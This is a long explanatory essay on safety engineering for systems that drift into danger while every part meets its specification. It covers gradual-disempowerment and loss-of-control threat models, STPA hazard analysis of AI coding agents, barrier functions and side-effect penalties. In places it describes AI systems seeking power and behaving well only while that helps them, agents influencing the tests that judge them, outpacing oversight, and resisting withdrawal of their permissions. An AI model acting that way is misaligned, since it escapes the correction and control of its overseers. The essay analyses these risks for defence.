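The second half of the essay describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only as long as that helps them. Such systems would be misbehaving, but they would also put society in a latent hazard state, in which people depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could trigger the failure.

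Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, doubted that society would stay in the gradual stage for long. He argued that if people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, such as that done by feeds designed to maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to do so, he expected them to lose nearly all control soon. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

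*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a version of the argument that does not require any AI to seek power. Its first premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well now. The second is that they do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. For example, a state funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. The third is that AI will replace much of this work, because organisations that keep people in charge will lose to competitors that don't. The state could then be funded by taxes on AI companies, and people would have less money and less bargaining power.

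Kulveit and colleagues also describe how the loss of human control could spread. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did. Companies that profit from automation can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. They conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to direct their own future, even if each AI system did what its designers intended. The economy might keep growing throughout, so a government that watched only economic growth would see no warning.

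People often respond to a danger after it causes a disaster, but noticing it beforehand may not be enough to make them act. Spain changed its rule on reactive power after the blackout, though the grid operator had already known of that weakness. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that people would try to protect their economic position through politics and culture, while companies would be using their growing wealth to change both.

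People probably also don't need to work to keep control of institutions. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and receive pensions. This shows that political influence can outlast working life, though only in societies where most other adults still work. Governments could also spread ownership of AI companies, or require human control in certain decisions so that no competitor gains by removing it. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether governments could enforce such rules, including across borders.

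The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on access. It defines a "state of vulnerability" as one in which advanced AI systems have, or could obtain by themselves, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once a catalyst appears. The catalyst might be an AI system with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction. This is close to a latent hazard state, but the definition does not specify whether people could still contain the damage.

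Stix and colleagues conclude that society is very likely to face a threat of this kind eventually, because AI systems will keep becoming more capable, economic and military competition will push people to give them more access, and nobody can rule out every catalyst. They doubt that the catalysts will disappear, so they recommend managing the vulnerable state indefinitely, with monitoring, emergency plans and permissions limited to what each task requires. The limit on permissions would have applied to the administrator account in run 3.

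Their conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose the chance of a catalyst starts at 2% a year. If it stays there, the chance of at least one within 50 years is 64%. If safety work halves the yearly chance every five years, the total chance never rises above about 18%. A small, persistent risk therefore makes the threat nearly certain only if people fail to keep reducing it.

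## Finding hazardous states when every part meets its specification

An engineer could check every part of a car that follows another at 45 m, or every program in the online shop, and find nothing to repair. The usual methods of hazard analysis could easily miss the danger too, because they search for failures.

In fault tree analysis, engineers start from a harmful event and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part can fail and work up to the effects on the system. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain how designers use the results to decide where they need spare parts or more reliable ones.

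A fault tree for the two-car example would have "rear car hits lead car" at the top, with a dead radar, worn brakes and a software crash below it. If engineers reduced the probability of each failure to zero, the calculated probability of a collision would also be zero, but the 45 m gap would still be 42 m too short for ACC alone to prevent a collision. An analyst could add "driver looks away" to the tree, but a search for broken parts would not identify it, so the analyst would have to think of it independently.

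The calculation also assumes that parts behave the same way together as they do alone. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Slides by Thomas (2018) describe two protections. One opened valves and ran fans to clear smoke, and the other shut down electronics when a battery discharged too fast. Each was sensible on its own, but after a battery fault, the shutdown cut power to the valves, so the smoke could not escape properly.

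### Two standards for cars

The car industry has separate standards for hazards with and without a malfunction. ISO 26262 covers harm from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, such as a camera with a broken wire. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers harm from a function that works as built but cannot cope with the situation, such as a camera that cannot pick out a grey lorry against a grey sky. It also covers misuse that designers could have foreseen, such as a driver treating hands-free assistance as a self-driving car.

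Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for its severity, for how often the situation arises, and for how easily people can control it. The three ratings together give a safety level from A to D, or "QM" (quality management), which adds no special safety requirements. These are the levels for an event that could cause severe injuries:

| How well drivers can control the event | Situation is unlikely | Situation is very likely |
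|---|---|---|
| Easily | QM | A |
| Normally | QM | B |
| With difficulty or not at all | A | C |

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) applied both standards to hands-free driving in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. In their example, a car is on an ordinary road near a motorway, but its system locates it on the motorway and offers hands-free mode. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The malfunction analysis rated the event QM, with a note that it was not relevant to safety because the driver is responsible for using the system only where it is safe. In the SOTIF analysis, the event had the same severity and controllability, but the manufacturer had to assess the remaining risk.

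The QM rating assumes the driver can take control. If drivers with their hands off the wheel can rarely do so in time, the same event is rated level A. Engineers choose the rating once, during design, but a driver's attention changes from second to second.

The SOTIF standard also requires a criterion for acceptable risk, for example that the car is no more dangerous than a competent human driver. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm mention a target of one undesired event per million km. To confirm it with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 3 million km of driving without such an event, with drivers as inattentive as real customers. The paper assumes that the hands-free system's risk exceeds the criterion. Its example shows that a malfunction analysis can dismiss a hazard that a SOTIF analysis would keep, but it doesn't show how dangerous the hazard is.

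### STPA, worked for hands-free driving

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. The method works for a whole company as well as a car, but a hands-free driving system like the one in the two Ford crashes is enough to show the steps.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, in this case death or injury inside or outside the car. They then describe the hazardous states that could lead to those losses. A suitable description is that the car is closing on something faster than the driver, at their present level of attention, can handle with the help of the car's own brakes. This combines a distracted driver, a stopped car ahead and motorway speed, none of which is a hazardous state by itself. The handbook treats a distracted operator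 as a cause of hazards, the stopped car is part of the environment, and a car must travel at motorway speed to be useful.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they receive. The driver switches the system on, sets the speed and can take over. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, using readings from its radar and cameras. Another camera follows the driver's eyes. The diagram alone may reveal a gap. If the eye camera sends its readings only to the alert timer, the speed controller will hold 75 mph whether or not the driver is watching the road.

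The analysts then go through each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The system does not brake for a stopped car while the driver looks at a screen |
| Given when it should not be | The system offers hands-free mode on a road it was not designed for |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | An alert sounds after the last moment at which the driver could have stopped |
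| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The system keeps holding 75 mph after the driver has begun to look away |

Each entry has to include the situation, because engineers would never build in a command that was always dangerous.

Commands that continue too long matter most for a controller that meets its target. Holding 75 mph may be safe while the driver watches the road but may become unsafe when the driver looks down, even though the command hasn't changed. An engineer who checked only whether the command was right when it began would approve it. The autopilot on China Airlines 006 was right to correct the first few degrees of roll, but it kept correcting until it had no range left. Only commands with a duration can be unsafe in this way. If the designers use separate start and stop commands, the problem appears as a late stop command.

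To find out why the system might hold its speed too long, the analysts work their way around the control loop:

- The system has accurate information but follows a bad rule, such as a timer that restarts at every glance.
- The feedback is wrong, because the camera classifies a phone above the steering wheel as the road.
- The system sends an alert, but the driver does not hear it over the music.
- The driver hears the alert and looks up, but expects the car to brake by itself.

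None of these scenarios requires a broken part. The NTSB found the first two weaknesses in Ford's system. The analysts would also list scenarios that involve failures, such as a failed camera.

Finally, they turn the hazardous state into a constraint: the car must not approach anything faster than the driver's current attention and the brakes can handle. If the car breaks this constraint, a second one requires it to detect the problem and either slow down or regain the driver's attention while a collision is still avoidable.

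The first constraint limits speed and attention together. Suppose a stopped car comes into view 150 m ahead, and the driver needs 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the driver could look away for almost 5 s and still stop in time. At 33 m/s, the driver could look away for only 1 s. A fixed 2 s limit on glances would therefore be stricter than necessary at 20 m/s and too loose at 33 m/s.

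### Hazard lists for AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it. The analysis starts from 18 hazardous states, such as the agent sending confidential data outside the company. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the research is urgent. The shutdown mechanism works, but nobody uses it in time. Another scenario involves an ordinary software bug, so the method also covers malfunctions.

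Carlucci and colleagues, in their study of coding agents inside AI companies, listed eight hazardous states. All eight can arise without a malfunction.

| Hazardous state | How it could arise with nothing broken |
|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task requires | Nobody withdraws an administrator account when the task ends |
| The company uses the AI's output without an effective independent check | Reviewers read the agent's explanation first and look only for what it describes |
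| Only automated filters decide what monitoring data people see | Agents produce more records than staff can read |
| Safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy | The company installs a better model and keeps the old safeguards |
| The AI works on problems beyond those it was validated for | A manager assigns harder tasks after a run of successes |
| The AI acts faster than oversight can detect a problem and intervene | The company adds agents but no reviewers |
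| The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | Agents write the tests that later check their code |
| The company cannot safely undo the AI's work or shut it down | Other services come to depend on a running agent |

For an AI agent that works faster than it can be overseen, the paper derives the constraint that the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up. As in the driving example, the safe speed depends on what the backup can handle at that moment.

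Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. Managers grant exceptions to permissions, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and each reviewer has more code to read. The same pressures cause all of these changes, and each one reduces the safety margin. If three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful changes, one harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check misses 20%, eight in 1,000 get through, although every check still works. The analysis used public documents, so it identifies ways safeguards could weaken but does not establish that they are weakening at any company.

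*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find out how people could lose control of an AI system. The prompts cover a simple control loop and do not fully address systems with several agents or AI that changes its own training.

### Evidence that the method works

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at a much lower cost. They cite presentations at workshops devoted to STPA, which Leveson created. The extra scenarios may also be trivial, so a longer list is not necessarily better. A stronger test would randomly assign similar projects to STPA or an older method, give both methods the same amount of time, and count the serious problems each missed. Few controlled comparisons of any kind exist.

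The best-known practical result comes from Google. Mylius cites a 2021 account of a pilot there, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. If they had done the analysis earlier, finding these defects "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If each worked half-time, the pilot took about five months of one engineer's time, and preventing even one major outage would justify that effort. But the estimate of preventable incidents was made in hindsight, and Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, also co-wrote the account.

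Google has a tool that reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. According to *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), the figure the tool received for a critical service in 2021 was far too low, and it calculated a much smaller quota, as designed. A safety feature delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but the system notified nobody that a cut was pending. Google's systems were in a hazardous state throughout those weeks, during which engineers could have corrected the error. The cut then caused a significant outage.

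Falzone and Sloss say that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis, but they do not compare this with what the same engineers would have found by other means. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes the company's changes to "pure" STPA that make it more practical for commercial software, so other companies may not get the same results from the handbook alone. Google and MIT staff were still teaching STPA together in March 2026 (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, workshop slides, 2026). This suggests that Google's engineers find the method useful, but a fall in outages would be stronger evidence.

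Results also depend on the analysts. The two AI studies covered similar settings but used 18 and eight hazardous states, and the handbook recommends no more than about ten. Only Mylius lists, as an action continued too long, an agent keeping access to data longer than its task requires. Carlucci and colleagues list no actions continued too long for any of their seven commands, and treat excess permissions as a failure to change permissions. They acknowledge that other analysts would produce different lists, and say that the method lets others inspect such choices but does not remove them.

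STPA gives no probabilities, because it considers the worst case. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and reduced them to about 30 types. They chose not to rank them, arguing that estimates made without data from inside a company would look more precise than they are. This is reasonable, but a company with three safety engineers still has to decide where to start. Since analysts trace every scenario back to a loss, the company can begin with the scenarios that lead to the worst losses. It will need incident records or tests to tell which scenarios are likely.

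### Whether "no error" only means a missing requirement

A sceptic could say that these systems did contain an error, because somebody left out a requirement. Google's tool needed a rule to tell staff about a pending cut. The anti-theft devices on the ferry needed a rule for movement caused by a ship carrying the car. On this view, engineers need better specifications rather than a special category of hazard.

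Thomas says that flawed requirements cause most software-related accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, distinguish verification, which checks that engineers built the system right, from validation, which checks that they built the right system. A system can pass verification and fail validation, so someone may have made a mistake even if every part met its specification. Once engineers know about a missing requirement, they should add it.

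Some requirements exist but don't prevent the harm. Kroll and colleagues describe a US healthcare model that selected patients for extra care, using past costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but their chosen measure kept them from seeing it.

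Requirements can also conflict. Aircraft software blocks the thrust reversers, which slow the plane after touchdown, unless sensors confirm that it has landed. When a Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the reversers stayed locked. The pilots, expecting them to work, increased engine power, which accelerated the plane towards an embankment. A less demanding test for touchdown would have released the reversers but might also release them in the air, and adding a requirement does not remove that trade-off.

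The right requirements change with the setting. McDermid and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people, while the same robot in a factory may mainly need a way for maintenance staff to disable it. Even in one setting, 30 yes-or-no conditions produce more than a billion combinations, too many for engineers to write a rule for each. Kroll and colleagues note that designers often assume only some of the behaviours the real system can produce.

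Engineers could cover every case with a single requirement that the system always stay in states where the available responses can prevent a loss. This is close to what engineers using STPA try to express in their constraints. But engineers cannot test a car against this requirement until they have worked out which states are recoverable, after which triggers, and how attentive the driver must be.

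## Writing safety limits on the state of the whole system

Engineers can test whether a system stays recoverable by writing a margin function, h(x). It takes the state x of the whole system and returns a number that is positive inside the recoverable set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a car on ACC, x has to include how quickly the driver would react, which ACC's own target leaves out, as well as the gap and the speeds of both cars.

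### From a sentence to a formula

The analysis of hands-free driving produced a constraint in words: the car must not approach anything faster than the driver's current attention and the brakes can handle. To turn it into a formula, engineers have to choose a loss, a trigger and a backup. Here the loss is a collision, and the trigger is a lead car that brakes to a standstill at a rate b. The backup is a driver who reacts after ρ seconds and then brakes equally hard. The margin is the distance that would remain between the cars once both had stopped:

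h = gap + v_lead²/2b − v²/2b − v·ρ.

For the original example of two cars at 30 m/s and 45 m apart, h is 0 for a reaction time of 1.5 s and −30 m for 2.5 s. The car can regain margin either by dropping back or by getting the driver's attention. At this speed, reacting one second faster adds 30 m of margin.

Some formulas have to allow for the controller's own delay. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, describe a program that derives safety conditions from a model of the system. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the track. If it brakes at a rate B, it needs more than v²/2B of track ahead. But its controller may wait up to T seconds between decisions, so the train may accelerate only if it could still stop after accelerating at a rate A for that long:

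distance left > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

A train travelling at 40 m/s with B = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 1 s needs 800 m to stop, and it may accelerate only with more than 860 m left. Between 800 m and 860 m, it must brake. Kabra and colleagues also require that at least one safe action always exists. The conditions don't otherwise restrict the controller, so engineers can prove them once and use them to check many different controllers, including ones based on machine learning.

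The definition of a loss can change which states count as safe. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) describes a plan for automated highways on which cars would travel in groups, 1 or 2 m apart. Cars that close together would probably collide only at a low relative speed. Suppose the lead car brakes from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard 1.5 s later. The follower hits the lead car at a relative speed of 12 m/s if the initial gap is 20 m, and at about 5 m/s if it is 1.5 m. The longer gap has the better margin if every collision counts as a loss, but if only severe collisions count, the shorter gap may be safe while the longer one is not.

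### Computing the recoverable set

Most systems are too complicated for people to work out a formula for the recoverable set by hand, so reachability analysis computes the set by treating control as a game. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The controller steers one aircraft away, and an imaginary opponent steers the other towards it. The opponent can respond instantly to each move but cannot foresee the next one. A computer starts from the states in which the aircraft are already too close and works backwards in time, adding every state from which the opponent can force them too close. The remaining states form the recoverable set. A controller that can keep the aircraft apart against this opponent can also do so when the other pilot is not trying to collide.

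The calculation also gives each state a value, which *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) defines as the lowest level that a chosen safety measure will reach under the best possible control. If the safety measure is the gap between two cars and the lead car is the opponent, the value is the smallest gap that will occur. For two cars at 30 m/s, this equals h.

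That case was easy to solve because hard braking is both the worst thing the lead car can do and the best response to it. *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) proves that a computer has to explore only a smaller set of paths in systems with a suitable ordering of this kind.

A closely related idea from viability theory is the viability kernel, the set of states from which a system can stay within its limits forever. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) computes it with an algorithm that removes every action that leads outside the current set of states, then every state with no action left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

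For example, suppose a car on a strip of squares can change its speed by one square per turn. At speed 4, it can slow to 3, then 2, then 1, so it needs 6 free squares to stop before a wall. At this speed, the first round of trimming removes only the states with fewer than 3 free squares, from which the car hits the wall on its next move. The third round removes the state with 5 free squares, because the car can avoid the wall for two turns but hits it on the third.

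Both methods usually divide the range of each variable into a grid, and every added variable multiplies the number of grid points. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a three-variable problem in 9 ms on a workstation's graphics processor. A four-variable problem took 16 ms with 31 points per variable and 0.22 s with 51. At the same speed per point, six variables with 51 points each would take almost ten minutes, and the values would fill about 70 GB, more than three times the graphics processor's memory. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) reports about 16 minutes on an ordinary processor for a viability problem with 1,000 points per variable. That calculation also had to cover users' different beliefs about how the shared resource behaves.

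Describing one car following another takes only three variables, plus one for the driver's attention, but a national power grid has thousands. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the usual shortcuts all have limits. Engineers can split a system into parts if its structure allows it. This is a poor fit for a line of cars or a group of servers, because their hazards come from interactions that the split may remove. Engineers can also solve the problem in advance for different obstacle positions, but the work grows with the number of things that can change. Neural networks can approximate the solution for more variables, but Weekly and Bayen note that these approximations are harder to certify.

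### Acting before the margin runs out

A controller also needs to know what to do while h is still positive but falling. A control barrier function is a margin function that comes with a rule for this:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The rule lets the margin fall quickly while it is large and forces it to level off near zero. If h starts above zero and the controller always obeys the rule, h never falls below its starting value times e^(−αt), so it stays positive.

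Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, apply this to ACC. They start from a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. That is a time gap of 1.8 s, so h = gap − 1.8v, with v in m/s.

Suppose the gap is 60 m, the car travels at 28 m/s and the lead car at a steady 22 m/s. Then

h = 60 − 1.8 × 28 = 9.6 m.

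If the car's acceleration is a, the margin changes at a rate of

dh/dt = 22 − 28 − 1.8a = −6 − 1.8a.

With α = 0.5 per second, the margin may fall at no more than 0.5 × 9.6 = 4.8 m/s, so the car must brake at 0.67 m/s² or more even though it is still 9.6 m inside the limit. The value of α determines how early the braking starts.

| α, per second | Fastest permitted fall in h | What the car may do |
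|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 m/s | Brake at 2.3 m/s² or more |
| 0.5 | 4.8 m/s | Brake at 0.67 m/s² or more |
| 1.0 | 9.6 m/s | Accelerate at up to 2.0 m/s² |

A car that waited until h was zero to brake, while still closing at 6 m/s, would need to decelerate at 3.3 m/s², just below ACC's limit of 3.5 m/s² at high speed. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it would need 5.6 m/s², which exceeds the limit.

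At every moment, a small optimisation program considers only the actions that obey the barrier rule and chooses the one that best serves the normal goal. Ames and colleagues require the program to keep the safe gap even if the car then misses the driver's set speed. In their first simulation, the car always kept the gap, but it braked and accelerated beyond typical comfort limits.

They then built a second barrier function that accounts for the car's braking limit. With braking limited to a quarter of gravitational acceleration, the car started braking earlier and took longer to reach its set speed, but it stayed within both limits. This version also allows for braking by the lead car. If the lead car can brake at 8 m/s² and ACC at 3.5 m/s², their formula requires a gap of about 78 m at 30 m/s, even with no reaction delay.

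The difference between the two versions matters because a barrier function protects only the set of states that engineers wrote into it. When a car at 28 m/s is 60 m behind one at 22 m/s, the 1.8 s rule gives a margin of 9.6 m. But with braking at 8 m/s² and a driver who reacts in 1.5 s, the stopping formula gives a margin of −0.75 m. The simple rule leaves out the lead car's speed, so it requires the same gap whether the following car is closing fast or keeping a steady distance.

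### Limits that move with the controller

A safety limit can also fail if the controller influences the measurements behind it. For example, a rule against deleting more than 60% of the backup copies in a single run would have allowed all three of the online shop agent's cuts, from 30 to 14 to 7 to 3, because each cut lowered the starting number for the next.

A barrier function on the shop's margin, the days of backups beyond the five it needs, would not drift in this way. If each run may use at most half of that margin, the first cut has to leave 18 copies instead of 14, and no series of cuts can leave fewer than 6. Both rules limit relative changes, but the barrier function measures them from a fixed point, the five days of backups the shop needs.

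Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, found this problem in aircraft that a pilot and an automatic system fly together. The aircraft receives the sum of their commands, and a safety filter reduces the automatic system's command if it pushes the pilot's workload above an upper bound or below a lower one. Workload here depends on how large the pilot's commands are and how fast they change. The lower bound matters because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation.

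In an earlier version of the method, the filter calculated the bounds from the aircraft's actual motion. Faulty assistance changed that motion, which moved the bounds, so the filter kept allowing the assistance even as it grew.

The solution is to run a model of the same pilot flying the same task without assistance. The filter takes its workload bounds from this model, which the automation cannot affect. Another barrier function limits how far the real aircraft may deviate from the modelled one. Switching the assistance off always satisfies all these limits, so the filter always has an action available.

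Uzun and Yildiz tested the method in simulations of an F-16 fighter following a changing pitch angle. The table shows how much the tracking error changed compared with the pilot flying alone.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter | Time the filter was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −30.2% | −12.9% | 58% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
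| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97% |

The filter removed most of the harm in every faulty case, though reversed assistance still made tracking 11% worse. But the simulated pilot's reactions matched the model exactly and never changed. A tired pilot or a gust of wind would move a real aircraft off its modelled path, so the filter might restrict assistance that was working well. The method also assumes that the pilot could fly safely without assistance. If an aircraft needs the automation to stay under control, holding it close to unassisted flight would be dangerous.

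### Other ways to write the limit

The usual security rule for power grids, the N−1 rule, is also a limit on the whole system. It requires a grid to survive the loss of any single element. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW and each is carrying 600 MW. Each line is well within its own limit, but if one fails, the other has to carry 1,200 MW. The margin function h for this rule is the smallest spare capacity left after any single loss, which here is −200 MW. At 450 MW per line, it would be +100 MW.

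The rule is practical because operators can simulate each loss in turn. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses but almost half a million pairs. The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as a single loss. For example, an operator who listed each of Virginia's data centres separately would have missed the possibility of many disconnecting at once, as they did after a line fault.

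Temporal logic can express limits that involve time, such as "the gap must never fall below 30 m, and whenever it falls below 45 m it must return to 45 m within 10 s". Its robustness score measures how far a recorded or simulated run was from breaking the rule. The score for "never" is the margin at the worst moment, and the score for "within 10 s" is the margin at the best moment in that period. When two conditions are joined, the score is the lower of the two. If the gap dips from 50 m to 38 m and then settles at 47 m within 10 s, the two parts score 8 m and 2 m, so the run scores 2 m.

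This suits rules about deadlines and recovery, which are awkward to write as a function of the present state. But the score reflects only what happened in the run, so it misses what would have happened if a trigger had occurred. A steady drive at 45 m scores well on a 30 m limit even if the driver is too distracted to stop in time. Engineers can fix this by including h in the rule, but they still have to work it out.

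Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, often uses a weaker limit. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam and colleagues assign a cost to each step and keep the expected total cost below a limit. Suppose the cost is 1 for every second with h below zero, and the limit is an average of 36 seconds per hour, or 1% of the time. A car could meet this limit by driving safely on 99 one-hour trips and spending the entire hundredth trip in danger.

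The program also has a reason to use its allowance where danger brings the most reward, such as following closely in dense traffic. If sudden braking is ten times as likely there, that 1% of the time contains about 9% of all sudden braking. A limit on every state would prevent this, but it is harder to learn because a program that finds the limit by trial and error has to cross it. Designers therefore need a model or a reliable backup before training starts. Average limits make more sense for quantities that add up, such as fuel use or wear.

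### Penalties for side effects

All these limits work only if someone has thought of the hazard. Nobody told the shop's agent about passwords, for example. AI researchers have therefore looked for penalties that discourage unnecessary changes without needing a list of what could go wrong.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The agent compares the present state with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if it had done nothing. It calculates how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach, and the penalty is the average loss of reachability. Deleting old backups would incur a penalty because the agent could no longer restore last week's orders.

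Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a related penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). It measures how much an action, compared with doing nothing, changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of extra goals, which can be random. Gains count as much as losses, so the penalty also discourages the agent from acquiring power it does not need.

To see how the two penalties differ, suppose both use the same ten test outcomes, and the agent can bring about all ten with the shop's administrator account but only six without it.

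| Action | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring the account | 0 | 0.4 |
| Giving up an account it already had | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The attainable utility penalty would have discouraged the agent from asking for the account. But both penalties measure change, so if an agent starts work with such an account, they discourage it from giving the account up, even though doing so would remove a hazard. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent also incurs a penalty when staff withdraw the account, which gives it a reason to stop them.

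A margin function measures danger rather than change, so a limit based on it can require the controller to correct a hazardous state. When h is negative, the barrier rule requires it to rise. For the car at 45 m with the driver who needs 2.5 s, h is −30 m, and with α = 0.5 it must rise by at least 15 m/s. The car can achieve this by initially braking at 2.4 m/s².

Designers could use a margin function for the hazards they know and a side-effect penalty for the rest, with an exemption for repairs. Deciding which changes count as repairs would require some of the knowledge that the penalty was meant to replace.

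### Where the limits break down

Every margin function depends on a model, and some model errors matter more than others. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) considers adaptive cruise control on a road whose slope is not in the controller's model. A 5% downhill slope adds about 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration. With the 1.8 s rule and α = 0.5, the margin could fall at most 1.8 m below zero, so an extra 2 m of following distance would cover the error.

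A slippery road is a bigger problem, because halving the braking rate in the stopping formula from 8 to 4 m/s² takes almost 19 m off the margin of a car at 28 m/s behind one at 22 m/s. Weekly and Bayen warn that a recoverable set computed in advance goes out of date when conditions change. Their solver can recompute a small problem many times a second with the latest friction estimate, but they have not yet tested whether this makes a robot safer when conditions change during a task.

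The controller may also be unable to measure part of the state. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, simulated a small drone that had to pass an obstacle in the worst possible wind while estimating its position from noisy measurements. They ran each method 2,000 times.

| Safety filter | Collisions | Distance from the obstacle's centre when the filter first acted |
|---|---|---|
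| None | 100% | – |
| Treats the estimate as exact | 70.8% | 0.78 m |
| Adds a fixed allowance for typical uncertainty | 0.2% | 1.29 m |
| Adds a fixed allowance for the greatest uncertainty | 0% | 1.63 m |
| Includes uncertainty in the reachability calculation | 0% | 1.41 m |

The last three filters allow for errors of about three standard deviations. With an allowance of two standard deviations, drones using the last filter collided in 1.55% of runs. Paudel and Borquez prove that, with an allowance of three, the drone has at least a 98.9% probability of being outside the obstacle at any given moment. This guarantee applies to each moment separately, so it is weaker over a whole flight. If 100 moments were independent, the guarantee for all of them together would be 33%. The simulated drones collided much less often than this would allow because the method assumes the worst measurements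 at every step.

A driver's reaction time is the hardest part of the state to measure. If a monitor estimates it at 1.5 s with a standard deviation of 0.5 s, allowing for two standard deviations adds 1 s, which reduces a margin of 0 to −30 m at 30 m/s. This allowance assumes that the standard deviation is accurate. Ford's camera classified a driver looking at a phone as attentive, and an allowance for random noise would not have corrected that error.

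Sometimes no available action satisfies the limit. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses adaptive cruise control behind a braking car to show that whether a permitted action exists can depend heavily on constants such as α, and that adjusting them during the drive can help. In another test by Paudel and Borquez, a simulated car used a barrier function that allowed for uncertainty, and the optimisation program had no solution in 13% of time steps. This happened when the car was heading straight for the centre of the obstacle, where a small turn in either direction did not immediately change the margin.

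Designers therefore need a plan for states outside the recoverable set. Switching off the assistance works for the F-16 pilot but not for a distracted driver. Arab and colleagues simulated emergencies at a T-junction in which a car could steer as well as brake. Strategies that included steering avoided 81% of the collisions and reduced the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. A margin function that only labels states "unsafe" cannot rank these two outcomes, so the controller also needs a measure of how severe each outcome would be.

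A safety limit reduces performance even when it works. The F-16 filter removed more than half of the benefit of normal assistance, although it was working correctly. On a motorway, keeping a gap of 78 m instead of 45 m at 30 m/s would cut the number of cars a lane can carry by about 40%.

A limit that depends on the driver's state can restrict the car less than a fixed one. With a driver who reacts in 1 s, the 45 m gap leaves a margin of 15 m, so the car does not need to slow down. It needs the longer gap or the lower speed only while the driver is slower to react. To apply such a limit, the car must be able to estimate the driver's reaction time during the drive.

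## Detecting a shrinking margin while every target is met

A car that could measure its driver's reaction time could display its margin in metres. Few operators can measure their margin directly, because they either have not computed the set of recoverable states or cannot measure part of the system's current state. They have to judge from indirect signs whether the margin is shrinking, and the figures they already collect are often the least useful for this.

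### Why error rates stay flat

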